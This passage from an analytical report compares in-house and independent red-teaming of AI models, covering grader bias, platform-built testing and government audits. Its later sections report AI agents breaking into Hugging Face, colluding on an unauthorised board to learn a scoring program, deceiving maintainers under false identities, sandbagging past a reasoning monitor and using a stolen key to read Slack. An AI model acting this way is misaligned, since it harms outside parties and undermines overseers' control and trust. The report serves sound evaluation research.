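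When a frontier developer buys a firm that could compare models from different developers, the other developers lose a tester whose results they have reason to accept. A purchase by a security company does less damage. Lakera, now part of Check Point, has ranked models from several developers in its *Independent, Real-World LLM Security Benchmark*. One of its older tables put Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet first and OpenAI's GPT-4o third out of 14 models, none of which was Check Point's.

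### Three customers of the same tool

How much this matters to a bank depends on whose models it uses. For example, three banks might all test their agents with Promptfoo.

The first bank uses OpenAI's models, so it stands to gain the most from the purchase, because the people who find a flaw now work for the company that can fix it. It is also the most exposed to a lenient grader or a lowered severity rating, since its supplier would benefit from both. The bank can reduce that risk cheaply by having another company's model grade a sample of the answers.

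The second bank uses Anthropic's models, so OpenAI has no reason to hide the models' flaws. This bank should worry more about neglect. For instance, the team might be late to add attacks on Claude or slow to fix the connection to Anthropic's software. The bank should also check where its test data goes, because OpenAI could learn from the results how a competitor's model fails in a real business.

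The third bank is choosing between the two developers, so a small bias could hurt it the most. Suppose attacks succeed against OpenAI's model 12% of the time and against Anthropic's 10%. If the grader misses a quarter of the successes against OpenAI's model and none against Anthropic's, the bank sees 9% for OpenAI and 10% for Anthropic, and picks the less secure model. The first bank, with the same grader, would probably still see most of the types of flaw it needed to fix. The third bank should have a tester that neither developer owns repeat the comparison before relying on it.

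### Open code, self-interest and inside access

One safeguard is that anyone can inspect Promptfoo's public code, and copy it if OpenAI neglects the project. A programmer could spot a grading instruction that favoured OpenAI, and users could maintain their own version without it. But they could not copy the attacks that run only on the servers, and Promptfoo says its remote service writes "significantly better attacks" than local models do. A copy would therefore start out weaker, and somebody would have to pay to keep it current. The company does sell an edition that runs every plugin inside the customer's own network, which solves the privacy problem but leaves the customer dependent on OpenAI for updates.

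OpenAI would also hurt itself by selling unsafe agents. The $50 million threshold in the worked example may not be very high for a flaw that could drive away large customers. But self-interest protects less well against flaws that harm people who have no dealings with the developer, such as victims of criminals who use a model to commit fraud.

The best argument for the purchase is that insiders can see more. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that joining OpenAI gave them access to research on the models and the systems that run them. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some of the risks. Promptfoo may well find flaws as part of OpenAI that it would have missed as a separate company. But a developer can give outsiders this kind of access without buying their company. Finding more flaws also helps the public only if the owner fixes or discloses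 them.

### What evidence would settle the matter?

The most useful evidence would be detection rates for each developer's models before and after the purchase. Researchers could run Promptfoo's February 2026 and current versions on the same set of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, with flaws that people had already confirmed by hand. If the older version found 80% of the flaws in every developer's models, and the current one found 80% in Anthropic's and Google's but 65% in OpenAI's, that would be strong evidence of bias. A fall to 65% for all three would suggest general neglect. The models have to stay the same because otherwise a lower rate might only mean that OpenAI's newer models were safer.

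The old version would be hard to run properly because Promptfoo may have changed its server-only attacks since then. Customers who saved their old test files could supply some of the original attacks, though not the ones that adapt to each reply. The researchers would also need to grade every answer with the same model and check a sample by hand.

Promptfoo's guide to the grader gives no detection rates by developer, and Agent Security Index had no laboratory results for any of the tools it compared. OpenAI could supply the missing evidence about publication by releasing a dated count of the flaws that Promptfoo's team has found in its models, including how many it has fixed and how many it has made public.

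## What changes when red-teaming is built into a deployment platform?

A bank that tests its agent with a separate tool chooses the attacks, the grader and where to keep the results. If the tool comes with the platform that runs the agent, the platform's owner makes most of those choices by setting defaults that few customers will change. OpenAI intends to build Promptfoo into Frontier, and Microsoft already has a similar tool in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

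### An automated test, step by step

Suppose the bank gives its mailbox agent access to a loan database and wants to test it again. An engineer describes the application, including what the agent must never do. A language model then writes attacks tailored to it, such as a message from a man who says he needs his wife's loan balance because she is in hospital.

The software sends each attack to the agent and records the reply. A grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts marked as successes. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate therefore depends on the grader as well as on the system under test.

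The software sorts the successful attacks into a report. Engineers repair the agent, perhaps by rewriting its instructions or removing a tool, and run the attacks again to check that the repair works and hasn't broken anything else. The bank keeps the results, with the date and the version of the agent, in case an auditor asks for them.

| Step | Separate open-source tool | Tool built into the platform |
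|---|---|---|
| Describe the application | The customer writes the description | The owner can fill it in from the agent's settings |
| Write the attacks | The customer can choose the model and add attacks | The owner chooses the model and the default attacks |
| Run them | The customer chooses where | The owner can run them on its own servers |
| Grade the answers | The customer can replace the grader | The owner decides whether anyone can replace it |
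| Report | The customer can re-sort the results | The owner sets the categories and severity labels |
| Fix | The customer repairs the application | The customer repairs the application, and the owner repairs the platform |
| Retest | The customer can repeat the same test | The owner may have changed the attacks or the grader since |
| Keep a record | The customer stores the files | The owner stores them, on its own terms |

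The platform's owner controls retesting. If the attack success rate against the bank's system falls from 6% to 2% after a repair, but the owner updated the grader in the same week, the bank cannot tell how much of the drop came from the repair.

### What OpenAI has promised and what it has released

OpenAI launched Frontier in February 2026 with built-in evaluation tools, and each agent had its own identity and explicit permissions, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). A month later, OpenAI said it planned to use Promptfoo to build native tests for prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, tool misuse and behaviour outside the customer's policies. It also promised to connect testing to the software engineers use to investigate and repair problems, and to add reporting and traceability so that customers could document their tests and follow changes over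 time.

Some of this seems to be available, but the red-teaming is hard to find. In November 2026 OpenAI advertised Frontier's evaluation loops, access controls and detailed logs of agents' actions, but did not mention red-teaming. By June OpenAI had listed its paid testing service, OpenAI Red Teaming, in its developer documentation without mentioning Frontier. OpenAI may be offering the native version privately, or may not have finished it. Until it publishes documentation, outsiders cannot tell which grader Frontier will use or whether customers will be able to replace it.

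### Microsoft's tools

Microsoft released its AI Red Teaming Agent as a public preview in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and bills customers for the safety evaluations that each scan uses. In November, it extended the tool to AI agents, with more than 20 attack strategies, but still called this a preview (Microsoft, 2025).

*AI Red Teaming Agent*, Microsoft's documentation for an older version of the Foundry portal, describes how a scan works. Microsoft supplies a set of harmful requests, such as asking how to loot a bank. Most models refuse these when asked directly. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, then disguises each request, for example by reversing the letters or building up to it over several turns. Microsoft also supplies the language model that plays the attacker and the evaluators that grade the replies. The customer receives a scorecard that helps it decide whether the application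 is ready, and can track results over time in Foundry.

Microsoft advises against using the preview for production work, warns of false positives and recommends that people review the results before acting on them. The scans use synthetic data and mock tools because Microsoft cannot yet fully isolate the test environment.

Customers who want more control can use PyRIT by itself, but their own staff have to put its parts together. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists five replaceable parts: the targets, the datasets, the scoring engine, the attack strategies and the memory. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment, finds that the tool supports long conversations, scoring and logging well but is weaker at following an agent's internal state and its behaviour over long tasks.

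A platform's owner could do better on that last point. Frontier logs what agents do, so a built-in tool could check whether the agent emailed the statement to a stranger, instead of asking a language model whether the reply looks harmful. This is probably the best technical reason to build testing into a platform.

### Who gains from a default test

Automated testing is already cheap. Erez and colleagues paid about $15 for a scan with Nvidia's garak, and $5.25 more to have a language model grade it, or roughly a cent per attack. The larger cost for a small business is paying an engineer to install the tool and interpret the results. A one-click test removes much of that cost, so some businesses that would otherwise have skipped testing will do it.

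Careful businesses could still end up worse off. Suppose 1,000 businesses on a platform each run an AI system with ten flaws. Without a default test, 200 of them use a thorough separate tool that finds eight flaws each, or 1,600 in total. The platform then introduces a default test that finds four, and all 1,000 businesses use it, including the 200, who give up their separate tool. The total rises to 4,000, but the careful businesses now find four flaws each instead of eight. If they were careful because they handle money or medical records, the 800 flaws they no longer find may be the most dangerous ones on the platform.

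The platform's owner also benefits, because it can repair a flaw that one customer's scan exposes and so protect all the others. Microsoft earns money from every scan and recommends its own content filters for applications in production, so a bad result may lead a customer to buy one. But the owner can also lose a sale after a bad result, because a bank that sees 12% of attacks succeed may postpone its launch or choose another supplier's model. OpenAI presents Frontier as a platform for its own agents, its customers' agents and those of other companies, so a customer could use OpenAI's test to choose between an OpenAI agent and a rival's.

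A worked example from Microsoft shows how much the platform can affect the score. In the same kind of scan, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against an application using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, 2% against one using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% against one using Hermes 3 3B. Azure puts a safety filter around the OpenAI model, and the filter caught many of the attacks. The 0% is a fair result for that application on Azure, but a customer who attributes it to the model could find that more attacks succeed after moving to another host.

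### Default tests as evidence of compliance

OpenAI and Microsoft both market their tools partly as a way to satisfy auditors. OpenAI promises records that help with "governance, risk, and compliance expectations", and Microsoft says tracking findings in Foundry ensures compliance. An auditor who sees the same scorecard from hundreds of companies could easily start to treat it as the required test.

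Such a scorecard might miss the bank's three flaws from the first section. Microsoft's older documentation lists four risk categories: hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. An agent that explained money laundering, forwarded a customer's statement and approved repeated transfers of $490 could score a perfect 0% in all four. The November 2025 version adds risks such as prompt injection and privacy leaks, which should help with the forwarded statement. But a standard suite is unlikely to find the repeated transfers, because they break a rule that only this bank has.

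A fixed suite also loses value as people prepare for it. A developer could train its model on the default attacks until their success rate fell from 8% to 1%, while new attacks still succeeded 8% of the time. If the suite is open source, criminals can run it too and concentrate on attacks it leaves out, knowing that thousands of companies have the same gap.

Flaws in the platform itself may fall outside the test. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches centralized agent platform*, Frontier connects a company's data sources and standardises the permissions that its agents rely on. If a mistake there let the bank's mailbox agent read the payroll, a scan that sends the agent hostile customer messages would probably miss it. The bank would need OpenAI's permission to look for the mistake itself, because OpenAI owns the platform. Outsiders can examine the platform by agreement. OpenAI has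 described work with American and British government institutes that included end-to-end security testing of its products.

Finally, the customer may find it hard to leave. If its old attacks, grades and audit records exist only on the platform, moving the agent elsewhere means starting the safety record again. OpenAI's customers faced a smaller version of this problem when the company closed Evals and they had to rebuild their tests by hand.

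### When one model family writes, answers and grades

The attacker, the agent and the grader on a platform may all come from one family, meaning models from the same developer with similar training. This can already happen with Promptfoo's default settings. Suppose the family has never learned to treat partial account numbers as sensitive. The attacker doesn't ask for them, the agent reveals them to anyone who does, and the grader doesn't flag them in an answer. The report shows no flaw because the same gap in training affected every stage of the test.

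Researchers have mostly studied a narrower problem, whether graders favour their own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether computer code would pass 5,685 tests. The correct answers were known because a computer could run the tests. The researchers compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failing code with how often it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code. For two Claude models the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8, and a few judges had no measurable bias.

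GPT-5's large ratio may reflect only a small number of errors, since it was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The largest distortion for any model was 10 points. Bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault, such as giving dangerous advice, than for those that describe a strength. Red-team graders look for faults, so they may be especially prone to this bias. GPT-5 is Promptfoo's default grader.

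Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI models favour answers from their own model family. Models from four openly available families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The researchers compared the support each family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support they received from the other three. This helped separate bias from quality, because a judge from a strong family is often right to prefer that family's answers. Gemma's answers won 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the others. That advantage of 8.4 percentage points was the largest of the four, and Llama's, at 3.4 points, was the smallest.

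Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word, and controlling for that removed 61% of the effect, although this correlation doesn't establish the cause. A more basic weakness was that the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

Results from earlier experiments were less consistent. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *UDA* (2025), the bias on one dataset ranged from -38% to +90%, depending on the judge.

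These studies mostly concern ordinary tasks, and the evidence on safety is thinner. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three judges on the psychological safety of chatbot replies. Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsher on their own replies. The judges also differed in general leniency. On one measure of safe boundaries, Gemini flagged 5.4% of replies as failures and GPT-5 flagged 28.6%.

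*AgentRedBench* (2026) comes closest to the situation on a platform. Anthropic's Haiku model filled every role in a series of attacks on agents, and GPT-5.4 then regraded 178 of the attempts. The two graders agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of cases. GPT-5.4 graded 100 attempts as harmful, including 11 that Haiku had graded as harmless, while Haiku graded three as harmful that GPT-5.4 did not. The paper calls this the opposite of self-preference, which is true of Haiku as the attacker, since it undercounted its own successful attacks relative to GPT-5.4. But Haiku was also the target, and as a target it benefited from lenient grading. A Haiku grader might be just as lenient with other companies' models, so this experiment can't show whether the cause was favouritism.

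*ADVERSA* (2026) tested this directly by having three models grade their own safety responses and each other's. With only 15 conversations, it could not detect a reliable difference between the two kinds of grades. For now, a customer should assume that a same-family grader may be biased, but not that the bias runs in a particular direction.

### A grader that misses 30% of the successes

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 attacks and 50 succeed, a true rate of 5%. The grader misses 30% of the successes, which is 15 attacks, and makes no other errors. The scorecard then shows 35 successes, or 3.5%. If the bank blocks any release above 4%, the agent goes live even though its true rate is over the limit.

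The engineers also never see the 15 missed attacks. If those attacks exploited various flaws that other attacks also exposed, the bank may fix most of the flaws anyway. But if all 15 used hidden text in invoices, the bank won't know about that flaw.

False alarms can hide the successful attacks that a grader misses. If the grader also wrongly flags 2% of the 950 failed attacks as successes, it adds 19 false alarms, and the reported rate becomes 54 out of 1,000, or 5.4%. That is close to the true rate of 5%, but more than a third of the reported successes are false and 15 real ones are still missing.

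A miss rate of 30% is pessimistic but not absurd. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of grading jailbreaks. One caught 84.93% of the real successes, missing about 15%, and only 53.45% of the successes it reported were real. Studies cited in *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that the style of a response alone can change a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

Software can add to the misses without anyone noticing. A grader may refuse to judge a very harmful answer, or its request may fail. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that many tools then record the attack as unsuccessful, and confirmed this in its own evaluation of PyRIT. If the bank's grader refused to judge ten of the 50 successful answers and missed 30% of the remaining 40, the reported rate would fall to 2.8%. The most harmful answers are the most likely to be lost this way. As a remedy, the Cloud Security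 Alliance recommends counting ambiguous responses separately in its test plan for PyRIT.

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters. They kept garak's attacks and the models' answers the same but replaced its graders, most of which look for fixed words or phrases, with a language model. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers, and in one category on 97%. The language model was right 89% of the time and garak's own graders 72%, judged against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. One of the three models under test was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so the study relied partly on a grader from the same family as a model it tested.

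### What a customer can check

The bank can protect itself against most of these problems at modest cost. It should start by keeping its own copy of every attack, reply, tool action and verdict, along with the versions of the agent, the attack library and the grader. It can then repeat a test on another platform, or check whether a score improved because of a repair or a new grader. If a platform doesn't allow this material to be exported, the bank shouldn't keep its only safety record there.

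The bank should then have a model from another developer grade the saved answers again. In the worked example, a second grader that also misses 30% of successes, but independently of the first, would catch ten or eleven of the 15 missed successes. A grader from the same model family as the first might miss most of the same 15.

The bank's method of combining verdicts matters. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from five families and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. That rule suits researchers who want to avoid exaggerating, but a bank looking for hidden flaws should have a person read any answer that at least one grader flags. Voting doesn't always improve accuracy, either. In the garak study, the majority verdict of three language models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model.

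People should also read some of the answers that every grader passed. In the example, 965 answers passed, but 15 of them were successful attacks. A random sample of 100 would miss all 15 about 20% of the time, and a sample of 200 would miss them about 3% of the time.

The bank may be able to detect data leaks without a language model by putting fake account numbers in the test database and searching the agent's replies and outgoing messages for them. For garak's attacks that try to make a model repeat memorised text, the fixed rules were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the best language model.

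The bank should also pay for an outside test from time to time, particularly after a major change to the model or the platform. The testers should write their own attacks before they see the default suite, so they don't inherit its gaps. They should look at permissions and data connections as well as the agent's replies, so the bank has to get the platform owner's written authorisation before they start.

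## Do outside testers find flaws that the developer's own testers miss?

Outside testers have found serious flaws in AI systems that developers had already tested, and developers have fixed many of those flaws. It is harder to tell whether the testers found them because they were outsiders. They may have spent longer looking or had rarer skills, and a second in-house team might have done just as well.

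### Estimating how many flaws remain

Suppose the developer's staff find 40 flaws in the bank's mailbox agent, an outside team finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. Together they have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), including 18 that the staff missed.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws neither team found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. In the bank's case, the outsiders found 12 of the staff's 40 flaws, or 30%. If they were equally likely to find any flaw in the system, the 30 flaws they found should also be about 30% of the total. That puts the total at about 100. The two teams found 58 between them, so about 42 remain unfound.

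With an overlap this small, chance alone could change the estimate a lot. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a range of roughly 65 to 130.

A bigger problem is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the example below, the outsiders find 60% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones.

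| | Flaws in the system | Staff find | Outsiders find | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard flaws | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The two lists are the same as before, but the system has 200 flaws. The teams have missed 142 of them, more than three times the estimate.

The method can also overestimate the number of flaws. If the developer shows the outsiders its list before they start, they will look elsewhere, and an overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 200 even though the system hasn't changed.

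No developer appears to have published how many flaws were found by both its own testers and an outside team. Outsiders would struggle to work this out because they would have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or the product it ran in. The organisations that receive reports also don't share them with one another by default.

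### Would a second inside team have done as well?

Even published figures on the overlap between inside and outside testers' findings would not show that independence helped. If outsiders found 18 flaws that the developer's team missed, a second round of testing by anyone might have found as many. Checking this requires a second inside team that has not seen the first team's results and has the same hours, skills and access as the outsiders. If that team finds 10 flaws that the first team missed, the outsiders' advantage is 8. If it also finds 18, the developer could have gained as much by using its own staff for both rounds.

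An advantage of 8 could still come from either the outside testers' different knowledge or their greater freedom to report. A developer could gain that knowledge by hiring different people, but they would no longer be independent once hired.

When an outsider publishes a jailbreak, the developer's staff may have known about it for months without disclosing it. The public sees only the published findings, so it will tend to credit outsiders with some flaws that insiders had already found.

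None of the published comparisons includes a second team of the developer's own testers to compare with the outside testers. They can still be informative, especially where the developer has described what access the outside testers had and what the developer changed because of their testing.

### Government testers in 2025

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had given the CAISI team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.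 The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It found a way past those protections after further work that drew on both conventional computer security and machine learning. Skill is therefore a likely explanation for the discovery. OpenAI could presumably put together a similar team, but it had already tested the product and had either missed these flaws or not fixed them.

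The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing earlier, in May 2025, on the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, and others described product configuration errors that let harmful material bypass moderation. OpenAI changed the product in some cases and its policy enforcement in others, and retrained some filters.

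OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than a customer gets. The testers could examine unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It acknowledges that some of these failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

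UK AISI's testing was in addition to more than 5,000 hours of other testing of the biological safeguards, inside and outside the company. OpenAI has not published how many hours UK AISI spent or how many of its reports described flaws that OpenAI staff already knew about. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. The difference between FAR.AI's three findings and UK AISI's more than a dozen reports may have more to do with time and access than with the quality of the testers.

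Anthropic gave both government institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses to prompt injection, disguised requests and several universal jailbreaks, but gives no total. The testers produced one of the universal jailbreaks with an automated system that kept improving a weaker attack. Another led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard, because patching that attack alone would have left related attacks possible.

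Anthropic let the testers watch the filters' scores as they worked and gave them its existing record of vulnerabilities. This sensibly saved them from repeating old work, but it would also have invalidated a capture-recapture estimate.

Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and had reason to present the collaboration as a success. The governments have confirmed the accounts only in general terms. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the companies gave it the in-depth access it needed.

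The accounts are strong evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws when they have nearly the same access as staff. They are weaker evidence that independence itself helps, because nobody gave a new internal team the same time and tools. Outsiders also don't always keep this access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not have it for Claude Mythos 5.1.

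### One safeguard and several groups of testers

Anthropic's classifiers had already been through three other kinds of test, and together these tests are the closest thing to a series of trials on a single safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the early tests.

Anthropic's staff ran an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. About 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against one protected by classifiers. The company also offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

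The version in the bounty was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a lighter one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

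The two groups of outsiders spent similar amounts of time and got different results. Anthropic had changed the safeguard, the questions and the rules between the two tests, so the difference doesn't show that the public is better at finding flaws than bounty hunters. The bounty's clean result applied to a version that the company never intended to release.

The comparison with the automated test is more useful. A success rate of 4.4% across thousands of prepared attacks gives little idea of whether one determined person can find an attack that works on nearly everything. The public challenge showed that somebody could, at least against that version, and CAISI and UK AISI found further universal jailbreaks in the versions they tested. Anthropic's staff might have found them too, but the company does not appear to have published results from any staff team that spent 3,700 hours on the same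 version.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called this the first exercise of its kind. The exercise comes fairly close to the missing control because the outside testers were experts from a similar company with well-developed tests.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the work in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with misuse, report wrongdoing to outsiders or try to preserve themselves, and whether the models could undermine safety tests and oversight. They used simulated situations and turned off some of the safeguards around the models.

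Neither company found a badly misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best in Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. But VentureBeat lists o4-mini among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks in both companies' tests. Both reports may be right, because a model can resist a disguised request and still help with one made openly.

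OpenAI already knew about some of these problems. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The exchange doesn't show how many of the other findings were new. Both companies tested models that were already public, so no launch depended on the results.

The main advantage of the exchange was that each company's models faced tests that their own developer had not written and so could not have trained them to pass. For the same reason, the exchange is a poor way to rank the two companies, since each test was written by the developer of one set of models and not the other. Although neither company owned the other, each was judging a competitor.

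### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR published its investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their actions were aimed mostly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

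OpenAI's report also covered communication between the agents and traced the incident to the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. METR investigated separately but relied on OpenAI's cooperation. An outside account can make the explanation of a failure more credible, and METR's judgement about motive is useful to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. But the two reports can't show who would have found the problem beforehand.

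Outside testers observed related behaviour in their own work. UK AISI recorded 19 actions in July in which models tried to compromise real people or organisations during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities and deceived the people who maintain software projects. OpenAI disclosed another incident the same day, from tests by the security firm Irregular.

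UK AISI traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 separate flaws. Counting actions instead of behaviours would make the outside testers look far more productive and would change a capture-recapture estimate.

OpenAI explains that UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits. But it had also given them live internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". By then OpenAI had seen its models break into real systems in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had reported three such incidents of its own on 30 July. UK AISI's new finding was probably that the models deceived individual people, though its test also exposed those people to the models.

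### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and UK AISI each based new tests on the summer's incidents and ran them on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both sets of results.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build similar traps into Astra's training, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks.

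UK AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%), writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Other AI models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not reach any real system.

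On 28 September, UK AISI added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reports that it happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate for Astra suggests that these runs used a different set-up from those in the system card.

OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests therefore ranked the two models in opposite order. Astra was much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test, but in UK AISI's it attacked outsiders more than four times as often. One possible reason is that OpenAI planted its target within the exercise, while UK AISI's targets belonged to people uninvolved in it. Another is that Astra is a better hacker, so it completes attacks that Sol would start but fail to finish.

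Astra may also have realised that UK AISI's world was fake. It often considered the possibility in its written reasoning, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. The finding is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

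A customer who read only OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) would have read that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope", but would not have seen UK AISI's result. OpenAI published that result in the full system card on the same day, which many companies would not have done. It also warned in an update that a zero in its own test doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit in practice.

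Insiders and outsiders agreed on another problem. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works badly if a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI found that Astra could follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. UK AISI got 93% and 48% on its own tests. The rates differ, but both found the same large increase from Sol to Astra, so this flaw would appear on both lists.

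OpenAI's staff also found things that the outsiders did not. They told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, although it caught Sol nearly every time. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeded in evading it, and ran out of time for the tests that would have come closest.

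Staff could also use private data, in a test that no outsider could have run without access to the employees' work. They took 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had both models redo the last step of each. The company's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it, without asking, to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

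The remaining finding by a developer's own testers is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. Irregular also tested Astra's hacking ability but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. Irregular did report that Astra could solve 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. Resources seem to explain the difference better than any reluctance by Irregular to report bad news.

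#### Attacks that the model had practised against

The prompt injection results show how an internal test can become too easy. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. The success rate of these attacks fell from 3.77% on the previous model to 0.21% on Astra.

Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, or 3.5 times lower for Astra.

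The conversion is crude, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Even so, both testers found a large improvement, and it was much larger against the kind of attacker that Astra had trained with. OpenAI is aware of this danger, and in its separate jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that it had kept out of training. A developer can get some of the benefit of unfamiliar attacks without outside testers if it keeps part of its own red team away from the people who train the model.

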